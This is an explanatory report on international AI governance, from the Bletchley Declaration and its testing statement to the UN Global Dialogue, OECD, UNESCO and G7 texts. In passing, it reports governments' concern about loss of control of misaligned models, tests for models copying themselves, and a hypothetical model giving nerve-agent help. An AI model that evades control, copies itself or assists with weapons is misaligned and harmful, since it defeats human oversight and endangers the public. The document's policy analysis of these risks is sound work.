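# The Bletchley Declaration and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: What Multilateral AI Governance Has and Has Not Delivered

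## What are the Bletchley and UN processes, and how can their results be judged?

International AI governance is the effort by governments to agree on how states and companies should develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it happens through two processes. The first is a series of government-led AI summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The second is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting open to all 193 member states and first held in July 2026. No court can enforce what governments agreed at Bletchley Park or discussed at the Dialogue.

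### Bletchley Park and Geneva

The British government brought about 150 people to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers and heads of government met AI executives, academics and civil society groups to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. On the first day the governments agreed the Declaration, which the UK government (2023) announced as a world first, with the United States and China both taking part. On the second day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some of them also agreed with the leading companies that governments should test the next generation of models before release. Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests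 advanced models and studies their risks.

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists four themes: the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries with and without it, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights with human oversight. Delegates also heard the first findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints to assess the evidence. When a reporter asked whether a joint statement would follow, López pointed instead to a summary that she and Tammsaar would write (United Nations, *Opening of the Global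 Dialogue on AI Governance*, transcript). They released the 18-page summary two months later.

Three more AI summits took place between the two meetings, and the tracks touch at points. During and after the Indian summit, for instance, a project of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups, sent submissions to the Dialogue, as the Initiative's staff wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The main dates are these:

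- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI summit, and 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joins them in October 2024.
- 21 March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development.
- May 2024: South Korea hosts the second summit in Seoul, where AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
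- 22 September 2024: The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that calls for the Dialogue and the Panel.
- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly sets up the Dialogue and the Panel in resolution 79/325.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Dialogue meets in Geneva.
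- 8 September 2026: The Co-Chairs release their summary.
- 3–4 May 2027: The second Dialogue is due to meet in New York.

### Why governments wanted international talks

Governments took AI to international meetings partly because its risks cross borders. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls many of these risks "inherently international in nature". For example, a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it nearly everywhere. A fraudster in a second country can then use it against victims in a third, where the police have no power over the developer. A government that imposes costly safety rules alone may also fear that developers will leave or fall behind rivals. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened in 2023, argues that rules must be global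 to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights.

Few countries build advanced AI, but nearly all are affected by it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The Panel writes that most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, and that even many rich countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, attributes more than 40% of the world's business spending on research and development to 100 companies. That figure is often cited alongside the others, but it covers research of every kind, from drugs to cars, so it measures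 corporate concentration in general and is only indirect evidence about AI.

Another way to judge these processes is by which countries took part. The Advisory Body took seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and counted which states had joined each. Seven states had joined all of them and 118 had joined none, including 48 of Africa's 54. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because one of the sampled texts was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so only G7 members could have joined them all. The second figure is more informative, but it has also been overstated. UN Geneva (2025) reported that 118 countries were missing from global discussions of AI governance "altogether", but the Advisory Body's sample left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions,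 all products of UN bodies in which those countries sit.

The UN used this imbalance to make its case for the Dialogue. In its opening statement, carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), it argued that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say over the rules. The UN has an interest in that argument because it can offer universal membership and the summits cannot. In the more than 1,500 written submissions before Geneva, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means help with computing power, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first.

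Diplomats call a process multilateral if it is open to all states, as the UN's is, and plurilateral if it gathers a chosen group of states, such as the G7 or the countries that Britain invited to Bletchley Park. A host who chooses the participants can keep the group small and make sure it includes the countries with the big AI companies, but everyone else learns of the outcome afterwards. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij writes that universal membership gives the UN process its legitimacy but also makes it hard for states to get past the lowest common denominator.

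### From chair's summary to domestic law

Meetings like these produce documents of very different weight, and a newcomer can't easily judge that weight from their names. The documents can be ranked from easiest to hardest to ignore.

A chair's summary is the host's own account of a meeting. Britain wrote one after Bletchley, partly to reflect the discussion and partly to set out its own priorities. For example, Britain wrote that "multiple participants" thought voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course, but it did not name them, and no government had to accept the sentence before publication. Nobody can hold a state to a chair's summary, because states neither negotiate nor adopt it. The same is true of López and Tammsaar's summary of the Geneva meeting.

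Governments agree on the wording of a declaration. In the Bletchley Declaration, they "affirm" and "resolve" a number of things, and the only enforcement is that a government can expect awkward questions if it does the reverse. The text contains no penalties, complaints procedure or provision for parliaments to ratify it.

General Assembly resolutions are more complicated, because the Assembly has authority over the UN's own machinery but can only recommend on most other subjects. The verbs in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), reflect this difference. The Assembly "establishes" the Panel, "decides" to convene the Dialogue every year, "requires" candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest and "requests" staff support from the Secretary-General, but it only "encourages" financial contributions from states and companies. UN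 officials therefore have to carry out the resolution, and the Assembly can call them to account if they fail, but a state that stays away from the Dialogue breaks no rule.

Companies also make pledges. At Bletchley, the leading AI developers agreed to support independent testing of their next models. A company that breaks such a pledge risks its reputation, and in some countries a consumer regulator might treat the broken promise as deception. But the pledge alone gives no government the right to test a model, and the company can rewrite it.

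A treaty is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. A group at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted one on AI from 2022 to 2024, and at Bletchley Britain and other countries welcomed the work as the first intergovernmental AI treaty. The founding agreements of international organisations are usually treaties too. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026, 29 countries signed one for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The other parties to a treaty can enforce it only through the procedure they wrote into it, which may be a court or just a committee that reads national reports. A treaty affects companies mainly through the laws that states pass to carry it out.

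Domestic law ranks highest. The EU's AI Act is the usual example, although strictly it is the law of a union of 27 states. Under the Act, regulators can investigate and fine companies, which can contest the fines in court. Legislators can also revise it. In 2026 the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, while its transparency rules took effect on 2 August.

Lawyers use the term soft law for written international undertakings that no court or treaty body can enforce, including declarations, statements of principles and most General Assembly resolutions. A chair's summary is not even soft law, because nobody undertakes anything in it. Documents that cannot be enforced can still have influence, and governments do sometimes change course because of them.

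### Four tests for a result

Almost any summit can claim results, depending on what counts as a result. By 2024 governments, companies and international bodies had already adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles on AI, but the Advisory Body judged that "practice belies rhetoric". Two years later the Panel noted that the people who run such instruments rarely measure their effects. Four questions help distinguish the different kinds of result.

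One way to judge a process is by whether it produced a text that governments negotiated and accepted, because only then can anyone quote its wording back to them.

One test is whether the process created a working institution, meaning a body that has staff, money and a task, and that keeps producing work after the meeting ends. The details of how a body is set up often matter. The General Assembly, for instance, gave the Panel's members three-year terms but asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources".

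Compliance means that conduct changed in the way the text requires, and it can be judged only if the text is specific enough that a government could clearly break it. The countries that signed up to the Bletchley testing plan committed to developing state-led evaluation "depending on their circumstances". A government that did nothing could say that its circumstances had not allowed it, and that would be difficult to disprove.

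A declaration is effective if it changes what governments do. People often confuse this with compliance, which only requires that a government's conduct match the text. Suppose an invented country, Norland, joins a declaration in May that asks governments to test AI models before public agencies buy them, and opens a testing office in September. Norland has complied. But if its parliament had voted the money a year earlier, after a faulty AI system stopped people's pensions, the office would have opened in September anyway, and the declaration had no effect. Neighbouring Sudland had no such plan. Its minister knew that other governments would ask her at the next summit what she had done, so she found the money and opened an identical office in the same month. Both countries complied, but the declaration was effective only in Sudland.

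A declaration can also have an effect without compliance. Suppose a third country, Ostland, tests four of the ten models its agencies buy, but would have tested none without the declaration. Ostland has not complied, because the declaration called for testing all ten, but the declaration was still partly effective.

Telling a Norland from a Sudland requires knowing what would have happened without the declaration, which nobody can observe directly. The dates of budgets and draft laws help, since the declaration cannot have caused a plan that came before it. Official papers that cite the declaration are weaker evidence, because ministers like to cite international commitments to support decisions they have already made. Comparing countries that joined with countries that stayed out can also mislead, because governments tend to join declarations they already meant to follow. The most persuasive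 evidence is that a government or company began doing something burdensome, which it had shown no sign of planning, once others were watching.

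## What did governments agree at Bletchley Park?

The Bletchley Declaration has ten paragraphs and came out on the first day of the summit, a day before a separate statement on safety testing. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called the Declaration a first step "as we begin 2 days" of discussions. Officials must therefore have settled most or all of the wording beforehand, so the researchers and campaigners who came to Bletchley Park had little chance to change it.

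### Which sentences ask anyone to act

The verbs in a declaration show how much governments have committed to. Governments that "affirm" something agree that it is true or important, while those that "resolve" to do something state an intention. The table counts the main verbs that the governments used to describe their own actions, as in "we affirm".

| Verb | Uses | Examples of what governments attached it to | What it asks for |
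|---|---|---|---|
| affirm, reaffirm | 6 | AI should be safe, human-centric and trustworthy | Agreement with an opinion |
| recognise, note, welcome | 7 | This is a "unique moment to act"; other international efforts are welcome | Acknowledgement |
| encourage | 1 | Developers and others should be open about how they plan to handle harmful capabilities | Voluntary action, mainly by companies |
| resolve | 4 | Work together on AI risks; step up cooperation on frontier AI; support a research network; keep up a global dialogue | More cooperation and research |

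Thirteen of the 18 verbs only express a view. The governments make commitments where they "resolve" to do something, mostly to keep talking and to support research. The strongest commitment is a promise to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, but each government decides for itself when action is appropriate.

In their main request to companies, governments "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. A developer could meet that request by publishing a plan, since the governments did not ask for test results. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, took the verb "encourage" as confirmation that governments were staying with voluntary regulation, which he thought "very likely to be insufficient" (Science Media Centre's *expert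 reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*).

Only one sentence in the Declaration contains the words "countries should", and it leans towards regulatory restraint. Under it, countries should "consider the importance of" a pro-innovation and proportionate approach to regulation that maximises the benefits of AI and takes the risks into account.

All this makes the Declaration very hard to break. A signatory that passed no AI law, tested no models and published nothing could still truthfully claim to have sustained its cooperation if it sent a minister to the next summit and a scientist to a research meeting. The only deadline is in the last line, where the governments "look forward to" meeting again in 2024, which they did in Seoul.

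Qualifiers loosen the text further. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times, and "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" occurs twice. These phrases were probably deliberate, because the participants included China, the United States and the European Commission, whose legal systems differ greatly and who would not have accepted a common set of rules in a single text.

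### Catastrophic harm and who is responsible for preventing it

In the Declaration's best-known sentence, the governments use none of these verbs and simply state that there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Their definition of the frontier also includes some specialised systems that could cause similar harm.

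The governments traced the danger to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means that a system might not do what its makers want. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published in September, had used a blunter phrase, "loss of control". The governments said they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI that makes disinformation worse. They gave no estimate of how likely catastrophe is or when it might come, and the declaration does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction".

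People disagreed about how much this agreement mattered. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, claimed that until that week the world "did not even have a shared understanding of the risks" (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, disagreed: "Agreeing that AI is risky is no progress," she said, because researchers had known it for years (University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023)). Sunak was wrong if he meant that nobody understood the risks, but the American and Chinese governments had not previously endorsed the same statement about catastrophic harm from AI. Having done so, they can't easily dismiss the idea as science fiction later. Trager thought the consensus on security risks was probably the summit's most important achievement.

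The governments also affirmed that those who develop frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through safety testing and evaluations. That sentence refers to "actors" without naming any company. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI programme at Cambridge, wrote that the governments of the countries where the big developers are based are responsible too. This responsibility is much weaker than a legal duty, because victims cannot sue over it and the text does not specify how much testing is enough.

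The declaration sets out a two-part agenda. First, governments would identify the risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them. Britain paired this aim with a plan for an international scientific report. Second, each country would write its own "risk-based policies", meaning rules that get stricter as the danger grows. This part includes greater transparency from private developers, metrics for evaluating models, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside government.

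The governments planned to share evidence about AI but set their own rules. This is a sensible first step, because countries that disagree about regulation may still agree about what a model can do. The weakness is that no government would have to change its policy even if the shared evidence showed that a model was dangerous.

### A list of concerns, with no numbered principles

One sentence of the Declaration mentions the protection of human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. Some of these terms appear elsewhere in the text, but only this sentence lists them together, and only it mentions human oversight. The Declaration has no numbered principles, although people often talk about it as if governments had adopted a list of them at Bletchley Park.

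That sentence is weakly worded, since governments only "welcome" the "recognition" that these matters need to be addressed. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at Bath, overstated what they agreed when he told the Science Media Centre that 29 countries had stated that AI "must be developed in a way that protects" human rights, privacy and other values. Governments did, however, also call all these issues "critically important" and affirm the urgency of addressing them. They defined none of the terms and did not settle what to do when two of these values conflict, for example when full transparency about a model would help an attacker.

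The Declaration does not contain the word "interoperability", which means that different countries' AI rules, tests and standards can work together. The word appears in the Chair's Summary, where Britain reported that many participants thought interoperability did not require uniform national rules. Anyone who cites Bletchley as a source of the interoperability principle is therefore citing the host's account of a discussion. The closest the governments came in the Declaration was to "note the relevance" of cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct.

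### Who signed

The original 28 countries were:

- Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
- The Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States.
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
- The Middle East and Africa: Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

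The EU signed in its own right, alongside 28 countries. The British government told Parliament that the signatories represented most of the world's population and economy (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). That is true, but only three of the 28 countries are in sub-Saharan Africa.

Early reports give different totals, mainly because of how they treated the EU and the host. New Zealand's public broadcaster counted "29 countries" as well as the EU, which seems to include the EU twice (RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023)). New Zealand was on Britain's list of confirmed attendees the day before the summit, but it did not attend or sign. It joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU, and Britain updated its website in February 2025 to add it. The Declaration contains no procedure for joining,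 only a general wish to broaden cooperation "with further countries".

China's signature attracted the most attention. Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, attended the summit, and members of Sunak's own party criticized him for inviting China. He replied that a serious strategy "has to begin with engaging all the world's leading AI powers". John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought the Declaration's value might be largely symbolic but called China's involvement perhaps the summit's biggest achievement.

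### The statement on safety testing

China did not join the next day's statement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. None of them is Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list.

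Accounts differ on whether China attended the second day. Rappler, a news site, reported that China was "not present on Thursday". The researchers Hall and Ray (2023), one of them a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, wrote in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that Wu did attend the leaders' closed meetings that day, but that nobody acknowledged it publicly at the time. If they are right, China attended but did not join the testing plan. Sunak described the governments that joined as "like-minded".

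The participants acknowledged that rigorously assessing the risks of new models is critical both before and after deployment. Testing before release can catch a danger while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Testing afterwards matters because people use models in ways that nobody tried in the laboratory. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued at the summit that no one could ever test complex algorithms exhaustively, so developers must act quickly whenever problems appear.

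Developers have to devise and run safety tests and find ways to fix the problems they uncover. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in their own countries, especially for risks to national security and public safety and for serious harm to society. Under the plan, the many countries that import AI would depend on the developer's home government for test results, which it would share only where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

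Most of the remaining text describes plans. Governments "plan" to invest in public testing capability and "will plan" to collaborate, share skills, arrange joint research and work towards common testing methods. Britain made the firmest promise, which was to have its new AI Safety Institute ready to assess the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

The statement leaves out details that a testing scheme depends on: which models qualify, how much access testers get, how long they have, and what happens if a model fails. It is more concrete than the Declaration but has a lower formal status, because it is a chair's statement of what one session concluded.

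Britain's later descriptions were stronger than the statement. In the Chair's Summary, Britain wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. Sunak called it a landmark agreement to test new models together before they come out. Felipe Thomaz, a marketing professor at Oxford, went further, complaining that the British announcement and a recent American executive order required government approval before release and so protected big companies from smaller rivals. The participants at Bletchley had not agreed to any such requirement, so a company could join the plan, receive a bad result from a government test and still release its model.

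### Proposals that Britain recorded and nobody adopted

Several participants wanted to go further, and the Chair's Summary lists eight "more ambitious policies" for later summits. One would presume that some models are dangerous and require developers to prove them safe before deployment. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, as drug regulators do when they require manufacturers to show that a medicine is safe before it is sold. Another would have governments test models earlier, including during training, when a developer can still stop.

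Participants also discussed limits on how often an AI system may fail, and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They debated whether open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, are too risky or whether their openness helps safety research. The other subjects were legal backing for voluntary commitments, election interference, and fair access to AI's benefits.

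Britain did not say who supported the proposals on the list, but the list shows that the Declaration was not vague for lack of ideas. The governments at Bletchley Park had specific proposals available and did not agree on them.

### Praise and criticism at the time

Many experts thought the summit had gone better than expected. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, from the Institute for Government, judged that the results would have seemed at the upper end of what was plausible two weeks earlier. Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management at Oxford, argued that the alternative to Bletchley "was not a better event" but no event at all.

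The most common complaint was about the summit's focus on frontier AI. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, published an open letter to Sunak. They wrote that people were already losing jobs because of algorithms and that lenders were profiling applicants unfairly, while the summit concentrated on speculation about remote risks (Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). The letter came out before the Declaration, so it criticises the summit's plan. Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar argument afterwards, saying that the organisers were effectively ignoring a decade of research on how to deal with existing harms.

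Others read the final text differently. Aldo Faisal, a professor at Imperial College London, welcomed what he saw as a shift away from risks inspired by science fiction. Tasioulas noticed that "safety" had stretched to cover human rights and development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". Readers could disagree because the Declaration calls everyday harms urgent but sets out a two-part agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk". The critics were therefore right about what the governments planned to work on, even if they sometimes overlooked the governments' acknowledgement of everyday harms.

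The British government had explained in September that it did not want to minimise problems such as bias, misinformation and mass automation, but thought national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle them. This division is reasonable, provided those governments and bodies do the work.

Campaigners also objected to the guest list. Kate Bell, of Britain's Trades Union Congress, said that unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 40 confirmed organisations from industry and 46 from academia and civil society. Most of the 46 are universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none is a trade union, though the AI Now Institute, which signed the open letter, was on the list. Hall and Ray noted that some guests outside government learned of their invitations a month or less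 before the summit, when British visas took three weeks on average. That made it harder for people from poorer countries to come.

The organisers replied that they wanted a small meeting. Matt Clifford, one of the main planners, cited the venue's size and the need for a tight focus (UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023)). The government also held four events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, an industry association, and promised to use the results in its planning. The venue's size is a good reason to invite few people, but it doesn't explain how the organisers chose them.

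Other critics objected that nothing was binding. Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, said the Declaration stopped short of controlling how companies develop AI. Trager compared it unfavourably with the American executive order of 30 October, which used existing law to place binding requirements on companies. Véliz said the summit would have failed if all that remained was "a toothless and vague declaration" and a few nice photos, but that it could still succeed if it led to a binding agreement.

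Britain's opposition Labour Party also wanted binding rules. Sunak accepted that they would probably be needed one day but defended the voluntary approach: "Legislation takes time, and we need to move faster" (DatacenterDynamics). He added that governments had to know exactly what they were legislating for, and that even developers were constantly surprised by what their models could do.

Sunak's argument justifies starting without a law, but it is a weaker justification for a vague text, because a voluntary promise can be as precise as a statute. Governments could have set a date by which each would be able to test models, or asked companies to publish their test results, without waiting for legislation.

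## Did Bletchley shape the principles in later AI frameworks?

Governments had agreed on most of today's international AI principles years before the Bletchley Declaration, though people often trace the principles to it. In May 2019 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, welcomed principles drawn from it. In November 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 21 belonged to the OECD or the G20 in 2019, and the other seven were members of UNESCO in 2021.

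The G7's principles came later but still preceded Bletchley. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, G7 leaders welcomed two texts from the Hiroshima Process, the AI talks that Japan had started that year (the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023)). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* lists 11 principles, and its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out the same 11 points in more detail.

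After Bletchley, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI. The United States put forward resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and China put forward resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Between the two resolutions, ten countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325 followed.

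The table compares the wording of all these texts on six principles. "Absent" means that governments did not mention the principle, or used the word only in an unrelated sense.

| Text | Safety | Transparency | Accountability | Human rights | Interoperability | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2019) | No "unreasonable safety risk" | Information that lets people challenge outcomes | Organisations answer for how their systems work | Respect throughout a system's life | Technical standards and data | Promote the principles, share knowledge |
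| OECD (2024 revision) | Adds means to override, repair or retire systems | Adds data sources, "where feasible and useful" | Adds record-keeping and risk management | Adds disinformation and misuse | Adds governance and policy | Almost unchanged |
| UNESCO (2021) | Prevent unwanted harms and weakness to attack | Tell people when AI informs a decision | Always traceable to a person or legal entity | No social scoring or mass surveillance | Open standards, to ease collaboration | Solidarity with the least advanced countries |
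| G7 Hiroshima texts (2023) | Test for weapons, cyber and self-copying risks | Publish reports on major new models | Internal policies, with monitoring to follow | No systems that pose substantial risks to rights | Technical standards, such as labels for AI content | Share information on risks and incidents |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Possible "catastrophic" harm; safety testing | Encouraged, about developers' plans | Encouraged, about developers' plans | One of many matters to address | Absent | Shared evidence and a research network |
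| Resolution 78/265 (2024) | Part of "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Notice and explanation of automated decisions | Redress for people whom decisions harm | Stop using systems that cannot comply | Safeguards, testing and standards | Help for developing countries |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | A goal beside innovation and inclusivity | Absent | Absent | Protect and promote | Between governance frameworks | Joint work on safety research |
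| Resolution 78/311 (2024) | Same phrase as 78/265, shorter definition | Only the word "explainable" | Absent | Must be respected | Absent | Skills, infrastructure and finance |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" technologies | Promote, with human oversight | Promote, with human oversight | Follow international human rights law | Between governance approaches | Creates the Panel and the Dialogue |
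| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | A subject for the Dialogue | A subject for the Dialogue | A subject for the Dialogue | A subject for the Dialogue | A subject for the Dialogue | Annual meeting and scientific report |

### Safety

An AI system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm, whether it works as intended, breaks down or is misused. The OECD used similar wording in 2019, saying that systems should function properly even under misuse or adverse conditions and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". UNESCO distinguished safety from security, which it described in terms of vulnerability to attack.

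Both texts are general enough to cover a faulty medical scanner as well as a chatbot. The G7 code of conduct is far more specific. It asks developers to test whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, copy itself, or train other models. It also lists the risk of a chain reaction that harms an entire city. The Bletchley Declaration, which all seven G7 countries signed two days later, contains less detail on dangerous capabilities.

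When the OECD revised its principles in May 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The addition resembles the concern about control raised at Bletchley Park, but the OECD attributes the revision to technological and policy developments, including generative AI.

### Transparency

Transparency means that people can find out when an AI system is in use, what it can do, and roughly why it produced a particular result. The OECD covered all of this in 2019, and wanted anyone harmed by a system to get plain information about the factors and logic behind the result so that they could challenge it.

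The OECD's 2024 revision added a system's capabilities and limitations and the sources of its data to the information to be disclosed. But it weakened part of the duty by asking for information on data and logic only "where feasible and useful".

UNESCO recommended more protection for individuals than the OECD did. It said that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct it. If a system seriously threatens human rights, transparency may require its owner to share code or data. UNESCO also acknowledged that transparency can conflict with privacy, safety and security.

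The G7 says developers should publish a report on every significant new model, with details of their safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These reports are meant for researchers, business customers and governments that need to know how dangerous a model is, and they won't tell a woman why her bank refused her a loan.

At Bletchley, governments followed the G7 approach but asked less of developers, only encouraging them to be open about their plans. In resolution 78/265, the General Assembly returned to the people affected by automated decisions and promoted notice and explanation for them, which is much closer to UNESCO's text than to Bletchley's.

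### Accountability

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for harm an AI system causes. The OECD's 2019 accountability principle was a single sentence, which said that everyone who plays an active part in building or running AI should be accountable for its proper functioning, according to their role. In 2024 the OECD moved two duties into the principle. Organisations should keep records of their data, processes and decisions, and should manage risk systematically at every stage. The revision also brought in suppliers, which matters because the company that sells an AI product often didn't build the model inside it.

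UNESCO's version is more legal. UNESCO said responsibility should always be attributable to a human being or an existing legal entity, not to the machine. It also called for audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers.

The G7 asked companies to set up internal accountability policies and promised to develop proposals for monitoring whether they followed the code. Governments rarely considered how to check compliance elsewhere in these texts. In resolution 78/265, the Assembly mentions "effective redress and accountability" for people harmed by automated decisions, but leaves the remedy to each country.

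### Human rights

International law already requires states to respect human rights such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair trial. Governments can use a declaration on AI to confirm that these rights still apply and to describe what would violate them, but a declaration cannot create them. Under the OECD's 2019 text, developers and users should respect human rights throughout an AI system's life. The 2024 revision adds that they should address disinformation amplified by AI while respecting freedom of expression.

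UNESCO said that governments and companies should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour. It also said that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Its members can apply these recommendations "on a voluntary basis".

The General Assembly was similarly firm in 2024, when it called on all states in resolution 78/265 to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights. At Bletchley, governments had only welcomed the recognition that human rights needed attention. The Assembly's wording is still weak because each government decides for itself whether it applies to one of its own systems.

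Governments may also agree on the wording but disagree about its importance. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to human rights in the Geneva Dialogue statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. It concluded that countries are divided over the need for a global approach to AI based on human rights. But leaving a phrase out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition to it. Japan, for example, had endorsed the Hiroshima texts, which tell states to abide by human rights law.

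### Interoperability

Interoperability is the principle whose meaning has changed the most. In 2019 the OECD used the word for data sets and technical standards. In 2024, citing the growing number of AI policies worldwide, it put "interoperable governance" into the heading of one of its recommendations and asked governments to cooperate across borders so that their policies would fit together. General Assembly resolution 78/265 uses "interoperable" or "interoperability" seven times, for safeguards, testing, standards, data rules and governance in general. None of these texts defines the term.

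Safety testing shows what "interoperable" can mean in practice. Suppose a company wants to sell a model in the invented countries of Norland and Sudland. Testers in Norland send the model 1,000 requests for help with making a nerve agent, and it gives useful help with eight. Norland allows up to ten such failures, so the company can sell the model there. Sudland accepts Norland's result instead of running its own test, but it allows only five failures, so it keeps the model off its market. The two countries' tests are interoperable even though their rules differ. The company pays for only one test, and both governments can interpret the result.

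This only works if the laboratories agree on what they are measuring. If Norland's testers count only complete instructions as a failure, while Sudland's also count partial hints, Sudland's testers might have counted 30 failures where Norland's counted eight. Sudland also has to trust Norland's laboratory, which may be under pressure from a company that employs many Norlanders.

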